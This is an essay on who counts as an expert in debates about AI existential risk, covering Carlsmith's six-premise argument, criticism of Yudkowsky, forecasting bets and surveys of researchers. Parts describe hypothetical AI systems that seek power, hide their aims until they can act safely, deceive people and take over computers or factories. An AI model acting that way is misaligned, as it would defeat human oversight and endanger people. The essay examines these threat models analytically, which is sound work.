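They test interactional expertise with an imitation game, a forerunner of the Turing test. As Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) explains, a judge puts open-ended questions to a full expert and to someone who has only interactional expertise, and tries to work out which is which. In one experiment, judges could not tell colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among others who talk about colour, from people with normal vision by talking to them about colour. But *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that people who were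 not well socialised in a group's language could be told apart from its members.

Collins also had relevant experience of his own. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, he spent so long among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves that he could essentially pass as one. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO. Barish was planning instruments four kilometres long, and Collins maintained that a 40-metre prototype had not taught Barish enough about noise to build them with confidence. Collins was not a physicist and had taken his arguments from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he could sustain a technical argument with the project's director.

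If Collins and Evans are right, a critic who points out that a philosopher has never trained a model has shown only that the philosopher lacks contributory expertise. The philosopher may still have the interactional expertise to judge what others say about training models. But interactional expertise is hard to acquire, and Collins and Evans warn people not to use the term to justify joining technical debates unless there are independent grounds for thinking they have it. They also suspect that it fades without regular contact with practitioners. That would matter a great deal in machine learning, where someone who learned the subject well in 2020 and then stopped talking to researchers would have missed most of what the current dispute is about.

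A reviewer in American Scientist objects that Collins and Evans confuse expertise with ordinary abilities, since they count even normal colour vision as a contributory expertise. This weakens the colour-blindness experiment as evidence about specialists, because few outsiders have spent a lifetime among machine-learning researchers, as colour-blind people have among people who see colour normally. Passing the test also shows only that someone talks like a practitioner. If practitioners are wrong about how dangerous AI is, a person who has learned everything from them will probably be wrong too.

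### Hybrid questions and squatters

Ballantyne's account of trespassing is harder to apply when a question belongs to more than one field, and he stresses that many do. He calls a question "hybridized" when a reliable answer requires evidence, skills or both from two or more fields. To find out what caused the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for example, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A question can be hybridized even if people from only one field have tried to answer it, so neither machine-learning researchers nor philosophers can claim AI risk for their own field just because they have written the most about it.

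Hybrid questions make trespassing easy to commit and hard to notice, because experts recognise the familiar part of the question and apply the skills they already have. Ballantyne cites research in which experimenters told middle-school students that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. A student who answered 36 explained that adding was "the kind of thing you do in problems like this". For much the same reason, a philosopher who is good at reasoning about ideally rational agents might treat a neural network as one, and a machine-learning researcher might expect a government to respond to an accident as an engineer would respond to a bug.

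Ballantyne suggests that experts retreat to the parts of a hybrid question within their own field, or make only conditional claims about the rest. He also thinks that most important questions require some trespassing, so people should never trespass alone. A colleague from the other field can supply evidence and criticism that the trespasser lacks.

All this advice assumes that someone can say who the trespassers are. The economics writer Noah Smith disputes this in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* on his blog Noahpinion. Ballantyne, relying on philosophers of religion, gives the biologist Richard Dawkins as an example of a trespasser. Smith asks why the subject belongs to philosophers, when clergy know about the divine and sociologists study what religion does to societies. He thinks communities of experts mostly judge themselves, with members recognising and promoting one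 another and denying outsiders the right to check their claimed expertise.

Smith accepts that this often works well. Chemists can get useful results with chemicals and tell others how to repeat them, while cranks can't. But where no such check exists, a group can claim authority over a question without ever showing that it can answer it, which he calls epistemic squatting. His examples include string theorists, who in his telling kept promising that their theory would become testable, and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomists, who cited one another's papers and won Nobel prizes, then gave very bad advice during and after the financial crisis. Other economists had been debunking the school's models for years, but according to Smith it stayed dominant until critics took the case to the public.

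Machine-learning researchers easily pass Smith's test as builders of AI systems, but that doesn't mean they can predict what much more capable systems would do to the world. If they claim authority over that question because they build AI, critics can accuse them of squatting. Critics can also accuse AI safety researchers of it. They have studied the question for longer than most, but they review and cite one another's work, and nobody can yet check their forecasts of catastrophe.

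Smith's examples don't show that outsiders are usually right. He celebrates Zeynep Tufekci, who argued for masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic when health authorities did not recommend them, but he also acknowledges the many cranks who spread falsehoods about vaccines, and he doesn't try to count how many outsiders were right or wrong. He notes that the people who exposed string theory and freshwater economics came mostly from adjacent fields. Paul Krugman, who attacked the freshwater school, is an economist. These cases are better evidence for listening to critics from neighbouring fields than for trusting people who have studied neither the field in question nor a neighbouring one.

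### An argument in six premises

AI risk is a hybrid question, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided it into parts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy. He asks whether AI systems that humans have lost control of will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He has in mind systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they would gain from having power over people.

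He gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column of this table, which is not his, lists the kinds of competence that seem most relevant.

| Premise | Probability | Relevant competence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Machine learning, economics |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Economics, machine learning |
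| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Machine learning, philosophy, economics |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Security, politics, machine learning |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Security, politics |
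| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Philosophy |

Multiplying the six figures gives the probability that all the premises are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Training models teaches a researcher little about most of the reasons Carlsmith gives. In doubting the fourth premise, he considers whether people will respond to earlier, smaller failures and whether companies will avoid trillion-dollar mistakes out of self-interest. He is pessimistic partly because countries have coordinated badly on climate change. For the fifth premise, he asks whether AI systems could break into computers, make money or take over automated factories despite the defences of the time. He also notes that people have held back from human cloning, and that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power.

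A specialist in regulation might accept every other figure but give the fourth premise only 10%, because she thinks companies and governments would react very strongly to early failures. She would cut the total from about 5% to about 0.8% without disputing anything about how AI systems work. She could not raise it nearly as much, because certainty about the fourth premise would bring the total to only about 8%. A machine-learning researcher who was certain of the first three premises would reach about 25%, but would still be relying on Carlsmith's judgments about security, politics and ethics.

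A person can therefore reject this argument using knowledge of only one field, provided she is right that a premise in that field is false. To accept it with confidence, she needs to be competent in the fields behind every premise, or have good reason to trust others where she isn't. This gives critics some advantage, but refuting one premise does not show that AI is safe. Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because they could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

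The reasoning depends on multiplying the probabilities of the premises, not on these figures, which Carlsmith calls unstable and asks readers to hold very lightly. His low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but didn't publish new figures for the separate premises.

The forecasting company Good Judgment put the six premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their median estimates in May 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The first three multiply to about 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, and the last three to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. (They put the whole argument at 1%, which is higher than the product of all six figures, but medians need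 not multiply exactly.) The forecasters thus gave a higher probability than Carlsmith to the half of the argument that depends most on machine learning, and a far lower one to the half that depends mainly on security, politics and ethics. Even if machine-learning researchers settled the first three premises, most of this disagreement would remain.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the forecasters. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the sixth premise, which he considered substantially a matter of philosophy or ethics. This mild credentials objection is reasonable, since skill at predicting events does not obviously help anyone judge how bad they would be. But a philosopher's credentials do not guarantee a considered answer either. When Carlsmith gave that premise 95% in 2021, he said he had not thought about it very much.

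Whoever divides the argument into premises influences which experts it seems to need, so even a careful division can involve some boundary-work. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar ground with a somewhat different list, which includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. That addition gives machine-learning researchers more to assess. Carlsmith himself offers a version with only three premises, the last of which combines the damage, the loss of power and the catastrophe.

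### Does every premise need technical knowledge?

Many machine-learning researchers would object that nobody can judge any of the premises without technical knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the related point that prominent people who warn about AI tend not to work in it.

Carlsmith's conditional probabilities provide a good argument for this view. To estimate the probability of the fourth premise, a political scientist has to imagine a world in which the first three are true, which requires an accurate idea of the AI systems in it. For example, early failures will give people little warning if the systems can hide their aims until they can safely act on them. How fast a system gains power may depend on how much computing it needs and whether it can improve without slow physical experiments. If she pictures a better search engine or an all-powerful genie, her estimate may be worthless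 however much she knows about governments. Carlsmith warns that people find it difficult to imagine fully accepting the earlier premises before they estimate the later ones.

This argument shows that the political scientist needs to understand AI, but not that she needs to have built any. Interactional expertise would be enough, if she can get it, and so might help from a colleague who explains what the systems can and can't do and corrects her mistakes. She needs less of either to assess the sixth premise. The technical facts still matter there, because how bad it would be to lose power to AI systems depends partly on the systems' goals. But once someone has described the resulting world accurately, an engineer has no special ability to judge whether it is a catastrophe.

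The same argument applies to machine-learning researchers. The third premise is partly about which systems would look attractive to deploy, which depends on customers, competitors, regulators and the threat of lawsuits. If a political scientist may not judge the fourth premise without technical training, a machine-learning researcher should not judge the third without knowing some economics. (Some critics go further and call machine-learning researchers the wrong experts on AI's effects altogether.) A consistent requirement for expertise in every relevant field would leave almost nobody qualified to judge the whole argument. Its defenders could accept this and conclude that everyone should be less confident, much as Ballantyne does, but they could not then apply the requirement only to people they disagree with.

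Carlsmith trespassed with help from more than twenty people, whom he thanks for their comments. They include Paul Christiano, Jared Kaplan and others who do technical work on AI. But he admits that the people he talks to most about these issues are "*heavily* selected" for being worried about them. Ballantyne raises this difficulty in a footnote, where he asks how trespassers can know that their collaborators represent the other field when they don't know that field themselves. Carlsmith thanks Yudkowsky and Hubinger but not LeCun, though he cites an article by LeCun among the objections he set out to answer.

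## Self-taught writers: the objections to Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people Carlsmith thanked, has no degree in any of the fields that the six premises draw on. He is an American born in 1979 who attended neither high school nor college, according to Encyclopedia.pub. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he first tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any mental work a person can, and then realised that such a machine might be very hard to control. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In its appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) says it mainly did technical research from 2000 to about 2022 on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. Since then it has mostly tried to warn the public.

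Even Yudkowsky's critics acknowledge his influence. Bostrom drew on his work for *Superintelligence*, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss his views in their standard undergraduate textbook on AI. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list the following month.

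### Degrees, papers, practice and fan fiction

People who dismiss Yudkowsky because of his background tend to treat four complaints as one, though they are evidence of quite different things: he has no degree, he has published little peer-reviewed work, he has never built a modern AI system, and he wrote Harry Potter fan fiction.

The journalist John Horgan mentioned Yudkowsky's lack of a degree in his introduction to a Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He wrote that Yudkowsky's writings "exude the arrogance of the autodidact, edges undulled by formal education". Horgan meant this partly as a compliment, since he also called Yudkowsky a stubbornly original theorist. A degree shows that someone has worked through a syllabus and that examiners have corrected at least some of their mistakes. The lack of one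 is most informative when little else is known about the person. Yudkowsky has been publishing for more than 25 years, so a critic can check his work for gaps that a syllabus would have filled instead of guessing that they exist. Self-taught people do risk not knowing what they have skipped, but a critic who can name what was skipped doesn't need to bring up the degree.

Most of Yudkowsky's writing has not been peer reviewed. His best-known non-fiction is a collection of over 300 blog posts, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Readers of a blog don't have the assurance that a few specialists looked for serious errors and found none they thought fatal. Yudkowsky has occasionally sought peer review. In a forum argument about an essay that called him "frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong", one commenter defended a paper on decision theory that he wrote with Soares.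 A philosopher who refereed the paper had recommended that they revise and resubmit it. This is short of acceptance, but the commenter thought it exceptional for people with no formal training in philosophy, and unfair of others to belittle it. The same commenter respected the two men's ability but described their confidence about AI doom as "genuinely crazy".

The complaint about practice has more force, because it concerns the technology that the warnings are about. Under MIRI's appeal for donations, a critic wrote that Yudkowsky lacked any "expertise, education, training, or research/engineering experience with deep learning", the training of large neural networks, which produces today's leading AI systems. Another forum user, who had worked in and around machine learning since the 1990s, said that practice had taught them many tricks that often solve problems, and a sense of which kinds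 of approach usually work and which end in disaster. The same user thought that MIRI had spent the 2010s on one of the classic mistakes. Yudkowsky could have picked up some of this sense by talking to practitioners, as Collins and Evans would allow. It is fair to ask whether he did, and to look for the answer in his technical statements.

The fan fiction is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that borrows J. K. Rowling's plot to illustrate ideas from science. Critics who bring it up are inviting readers to laugh, but it is hard to see how it supports their objection, since writing fan fiction does not make anyone worse at judging whether a machine can be controlled.

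### The quarrel under the fundraiser

MIRI asked for $6 million in late 2025 and raised about $3.4 million, counting matching funds. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI called this the best result in its history. The critic who complained about Yudkowsky's lack of experience argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want their giving to do as much good as possible, that a request of this size called for close scrutiny of his competence. That scrutiny was warranted because few donors can check the whole case themselves, so MIRI was asking them to rely partly on its staff's judgment.

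Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but stressed that he could not speak for Yudkowsky, replied that some experts' low opinion of Yudkowsky proves nothing, because one can usually find "someone with credentials in a field who will say almost anything". He argued that a donor who wants to defer to experts should look at the balance of their opinion. He thought experts were fairly evenly split and plenty of respected figures considered Yudkowsky worth listening to. He said he trusted Hinton, who had reservations but did not dismiss Yudkowsky for lacking some technical skill.

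The critic answered that Sabien had changed the subject. Hinton shares the worry about extinction, but the critic knew of nothing he had said about whether Yudkowsky understands deep learning, and asked which prominent expert had vouched that he does. The critic was right to separate the two questions. But Hinton's agreement makes Yudkowsky's competence matter less, because a donor who wants an eminent scientist's word that the danger is real can take Hinton's. Hinton is much less confident than Yudkowsky, however. His estimate was 10% to 20%, while Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction close to 100%, so readers who accept the higher figure are relying on Yudkowsky's arguments or his word.

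Sabien also replied that knowledge of deep learning is mostly irrelevant. Yudkowsky uses the comparison of a game against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that it will win, even without being able to predict its moves. Sabien said that whether AGI would come from deep learning or from symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand, was likewise never crucial to the argument, which depends on how capable the system is and how precisely people can set its goals. The critic did not believe that any argument could cover every imaginable kind of AGI. If deep learning produces minds much like human ones, or unlike them in some harmless way, near-certain extinction does not follow.

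A third participant thought that Sabien was defending the claim that superhuman AI will be hard to make safe, which is easier to defend than the book's claim that it will kill everybody. An AI might win and then strike a deal with people, or it might care about nothing and remain a tool. This participant argued that Yudkowsky needs the details of how real systems work to rule out such outcomes.

The chess comparison supports the part of the argument about power. However, Stockfish tries to win because its programmers set it that task. Understanding training helps with the separate question of whether training will give an AI system an aim that conflicts with human survival. A doctorate in machine learning may still not be enough to answer it, since Hinton and LeCun understand training as well as anyone and disagree about the danger.

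Yudkowsky's defenders can also point to the researchers who have answered him. Within weeks of his publishing "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022, Christiano responded with a list of points of agreement and disagreement. Such attention is a good reason for a newcomer to read Yudkowsky, but it does not show that he is right, since researchers can take the time to answer him and still disagree, as Christiano did on some points.

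Another commenter was not persuaded by counting experts. This person recalled that in 2005–2015 most experts thought superhuman AI was too far off to worry about, while people who looked at the arguments could already see the danger. Sabien agreed that anyone able to assess the arguments doesn't need a consensus, which is also the position of Yudkowsky's "Argument Screens Off Authority". Sabien's advice about the balance of opinion was for people who were going to defer anyway.

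The critic was less accurate about history, claiming that in about 2015 Yudkowsky still expected symbolic AI to produce AGI, and that he then switched to deep learning without explanation. Another user cited a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that systems usually called "good old-fashioned AI" would never be a general intelligence, however large the computer. In January 2026 the critic added a note admitting to misremembering important details of old Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and a colleague, and asked readers to treat those recollections as unreliable.

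### What his forecasts are worth

The most serious case against relying on Yudkowsky's judgment concerns his record, not his schooling. Ben Garfinkel (2022) made it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, after Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that extinction was almost certain. Garfinkel, who has also written about the arguments for AI risk, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, in percent. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and said that he was mostly not assessing them. He advised people to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. In a footnote he added that some people are too dismissive of Yudkowsky because they make too much of his lack of traditional credentials.

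Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence. The last column of this table draws on his own caveats and the replies he received.

| Period | Garfinkel's example | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms, would arrive by 2010, and expected it to cause extinction by default | He was about 20, and has since disowned everything he wrote up to 2001 |
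| 2001 | He expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The original passage calls this "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding |
| 2008 | He expected a small team with little computing power to build an AI that would rewrite itself and suddenly transform the world | Progress has since taken vast amounts of computing power and data, but some safety researchers still expect a sudden jump |
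| Early 2010s | He put the chance of doom at around 50% on arguments that had important gaps | Other researchers consider those arguments sound |
| Mid-2010s | He leaned on theorems about rational choice to argue that advanced AI would be dangerous | Garfinkel later said he might drop this example |
| Up to 2022 | He had not publicly taken these errors into account | He had mocked his own 1999 forecasts in a written dialogue |

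The 2008 example comes from a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who put more weight on computing power and "content", or data. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side fits the following decade better, though he notes that Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand that now looks like a dead end. According to Garfinkel's main text, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Yudkowsky's own words, quoted in a footnote, are milder. He said the figure "doesn't sound right" except for the final stretch, after the AI had acquired nanotechnology, and he allowed some years for the AI to reach a critical point first. Even so, Garfinkel is right that this was an extreme forecast that needed much stronger support than Yudkowsky gave it. One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that a person's genetic information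 fits into less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel replies that even if a short program could in principle produce a human-level mind, the main obstacle might still be the computing power needed to train it.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would surely look better. Critics did not think that admitting to cherry-picking excused it. One commenter compared the two oldest examples to digging up someone's school essays and offered to write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism. The commenter also pointed out that Yudkowsky still holds the views in the three disputed examples. Garfinkel could argue that those views were wrong, but he could hardly blame Yudkowsky for not admitting mistakes that Yudkowsky did not think he had made.

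Selection greatly weakens this kind of evidence. Six failures in a hundred bold forecasts would be a very good record, but six in seven would be a terrible one. Readers of Garfinkel's list do not know how many forecasts Yudkowsky made, and the total is hard to find out because he has seldom made forecasts that anyone could score. He once wrote, "I consider naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity."

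The nanotechnology forecast is more informative than its age suggests because in it, as in his current warning, Yudkowsky claimed that a new technology would soon kill everyone unless someone intervened. Garfinkel rejected the comparison with a school essay because very few 20-year-olds conclude that an emerging technology will probably destroy the world within about a decade, and then start an organisation to prevent it. One of Garfinkel's critics counted this in Yudkowsky's favour, since most people with alarming opinions do nothing about them. The forecast remains part of Yudkowsky's record even if he disowns it, although disowning it would count for something if he had changed how he makes forecasts. In the dialogue he blamed the errors partly on not yet having learned to put probability distributions on his predictions. He also objected to treating one young man's mistakes as proof that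 nobody else can do better.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to ranking people this way. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people with clean records never made a big claim. A reader who marks people down for every visible error will, on his account, end up deferring to cautious people who are themselves deferring to somebody else. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would correct for that and still take his general outlook very seriously. Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight.

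Rohin Shah, another researcher in the discussion, explained why the probabilities matter. Suppose a donor is considering funding work to prevent an engineered pandemic that could end humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, that work makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance of doom from AI is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, but the calculation is sound. Someone deciding what to read next can follow Ngo and ignore Yudkowsky's exact number, but a donor dividing money between the two dangers has to take it into account.

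Garfinkel later conceded that his central claim, about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, was "importantly under-supported" because he had not weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and his early insights. He also regretted not explaining how he had found the examples, which were the ones that came to mind after he had read many old papers and mailing lists. He had originally meant to present them as the beliefs that drove each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but realised that he could not defend that. He still thought that they pointed to a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

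Even a selected list of this kind gives a reader good reason not to adopt near-certainty on Yudkowsky's word.

### Gold at the Olympiad

One of Yudkowsky's forecasts did get a clean test.

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school pupils attempt six very hard problems. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, and said he would have to look into the matter before saying how much higher he would go.

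Christiano also worked out the stakes in advance. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, which is a likelihood ratio of 2, or one "bit" of credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would have given that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%, a ratio of about 1.1, or roughly an eighth of a bit:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1  and  log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13

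*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think officially achieved the same score on the same five problems. Christiano confirmed that he had lost. He had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%, and neither system solved problem 6.

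On the simplest reading, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano first wrote something like this, then moved it to a footnote after a commenter objected that a shift of about 5% would be more sensible. Neither man had thought about the question for long. Unless Yudkowsky's true estimate was far above the minimum he gave, he thought gold was more likely not to happen. People discussing the bet guessed that most deep-learning researchers would have gone higher than 16%, so the result does little to distinguish him from the practitioners whose experience he lacks.

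Christiano's explanation of his own error bears more directly on credentials. He had competed at the Olympiad in 2008. In a statement reproduced in Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, written before the 2025 contest, he said that he had at first considered gold out of reach by 2025, and called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own domain. He raised his estimate after looking at past problems, but thought the bias had still lowered his final number. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had made a bigger mistake despite more relevant training. As a doctoral student in 2021, he predicted that AI would score 30% on a much easier mathematics test by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

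None of this reveals much about extinction, because a forecaster can be right about a mathematics contest and badly wrong about whether machines will kill people. Christiano did say beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very sudden takeoff in AI abilities from 30% to 50%, but he described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field in which he had never worked. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gave the medals even less weight, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones that AI systems could already solve.

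### How reviewers treated the book

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could write about its argument or about Yudkowsky himself. The Argument's reviewer, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, admitted being tempted to write about Yudkowsky but chose not to, because if a book predicts everyone's death, "the only question that matters" is whether it is correct. Transformer's reviewer opened by comparing Yudkowsky's life to a Greek tragedy, and complained that a book that ought to be a wake-up call was a chore to read. That helps people decide whether to buy the book, but it has no bearing on whether the thesis is correct.

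The harshest remark about Yudkowsky's associates appears to have come from the *New York Times*, which likened the book to Scientology, according to Marcus's *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* Marcus contrasted this with the physicist Max Tegmark's praise for "the most important book of the decade" and placed the truth somewhere in between. Readers may learn something about the book's admirers from the comparison to Scientology, but not whether its claim about machines is true. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Zvi found Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky in the same newspaper fair and mostly accurate.

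In his review for his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses a different worry about the messenger. Some people who fear AI want to keep the goodwill of universities, companies and governments, which in his words prefer "normal clean-shaven interlocutors who don't emit spittle whenever they talk". MIRI's staff believe that the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped messages and will respond to a blunt one. Both sides are arguing about who can persuade an audience, and Yudkowsky's warning could be right even if he is the wrong person to deliver it.

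Yudkowsky's standing raised one reader's expectations but did not make up for the explanation he found missing. The reviewer in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* knew that eminent AI researchers had signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and regarded Yudkowsky as the founder of AI safety, with over twenty years in the field. He therefore expected a detailed account of how modern systems work and why advanced ones could be dangerous, and was disappointed not to find one.

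Collier begins *More Was Possible*, the review that engages most closely with the book's argument, with a small objection to the reviewer's own credentials. Asking whether readers should take the book seriously, Collier says "I am not the most qualified person to answer this question", then answers it anyway. Collier's main complaint is that Yudkowsky has not changed his conclusions as AI has changed. The systems he described in 2008 were hand-coded, and for years he was highly sceptical of neural networks, which he has since admitted was a mistake. The new book is about neural networks, which are designed and trained in a completely different way, yet it reaches the same conclusions. Collier says the change might matter because the most capable systems learn from text written by people, and so take in human values and ways of thinking.

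Sabien replied that the book's online supplement deals with this point at length, and that deep learning makes the problem worse because engineers now grow systems they do not understand instead of building them part by part. Keeping the same conclusion about a new kind of system is not necessarily closed-minded, because the argument may never have depended on how AI systems work. But Collier's point about human text is a specific reason to expect a different outcome, and it needs a specific answer regardless of Collier's or Yudkowsky's qualifications.

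In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also addressed the content of Yudkowsky's argument, without using his background to rebut it. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, which works on automating jobs. Critics tell them that this work will destroy the world. They wanted to respond but could find no single text that unites the AI safety community, so they chose the book by Yudkowsky, the community's "central figure".

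Their title calls the story unfalsifiable, which means that nothing anyone could observe would count against it. A prediction that AI systems will turn on people only once they are powerful enough to win comes close to that. Good behaviour in today's systems would not refute it, and decisive evidence would come too late to use.

Sabien gave a partial answer under the fundraiser. MIRI has said for years that AI systems would develop unintended drives, deceive people and exploit flaws in the goals set for them, and he thinks the behaviour of current systems is confirming this. If so, the theory makes testable predictions, but then he cannot treat good behaviour as meaningless. By the rules of probability, if seeing deception makes the theory more probable, looking properly for deception and not finding it must make the theory less probable, even if only slightly. Sabien's examples also support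 the modest claim that advanced AI will be hard to make safe much more strongly than they support the claim that extinction is nearly certain.

Readers may suspect Barnett and colleagues of defending their business. That would be a reason to discount their word on whether their work is safe, just as Yudkowsky's record is a reason to discount his word on the probability of doom. But readers can work out whether anyone could test the book's prediction in time without trusting either side.

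## Philosophers and other outsiders who warn of catastrophe

Critics can fault Yudkowsky for lacking a degree, but that objection hardly applies to the physicist Stephen Hawking or the astronomer Martin Rees. The usual complaint about such people is that their knowledge belongs to another field. Rodney Brooks, who had directed MIT's main AI laboratory and co-founded the robot company iRobot, made this complaint in a July 2017 interview. He said that Hawking, Rees and others who called AI an existential threat had in common that "they don't work in AI themselves". The blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) reproduces the interview, agrees with Brooks, and praises him as someone who "actually builds robots unlike the famous guys who fret most in public".

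Brooks was responding to Elon Musk, who had just described AI as the biggest risk facing civilisation and called for regulation. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports that Brooks repeated his remark to an audience at MIT and suggested discussing regulation of the self-driving system in Musk's cars instead. Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, also opposed Musk's call for regulation, saying, "We will always be in charge of our technology." Musk made the same kind of objection that month when he accused Mark Zuckerberg of failing to understand AI. AIwire (2017) pointed out that Brooks was saying this about Musk.

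Brooks did give a reason for thinking outsiders get this wrong. People who work in AI know how hard it is to get anything to work well enough to sell. Outsiders see an impressive performance and judge the machine as they would a person. Someone who plays the board game Go brilliantly is probably clever in other ways, but a program that plays as well may be unable to do anything else.

The argument is that progress is slower than outsiders imagine, so dangerous machines are a long way off and nobody needs to worry about them yet. Brooks's experience is good evidence for the premise about progress, at least in robotics. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone eventually built a machine more capable than people. The difficulty he described could even be a reason for concern. If skilled engineers struggle to make a vacuum cleaner do what they want in an ordinary living room,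 they may also struggle to make a far more powerful machine do what they want.

Brooks's generalisation was also false when he made it. Stuart Russell, whose textbook many AI researchers had studied as undergraduates, had publicly defended the warnings a few months earlier, in a dispute about Nick Bostrom.

### Etzioni's poll

Bostrom's critic in that dispute was Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. In September 2016 Etzioni published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. He wrote in the opening, which Woord's *The Era of AI* reproduces, that alarming headlines about killer machines owed much to "the work of one man", Bostrom.

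Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers, and he answered with a survey of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. The AAAI honours fellows for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%.

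| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Since 92.5% of respondents had chosen a later date or "never", he concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. The article's subtitle described them as "the people who should really know".

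Russell was one of the people Etzioni had asked. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell was worried, but Etzioni had counted his answer, "more than 25 years", as evidence that he was not. Bostrom might well have given the same answer, since he had written that the researchers in his own surveys put too little probability on late dates.

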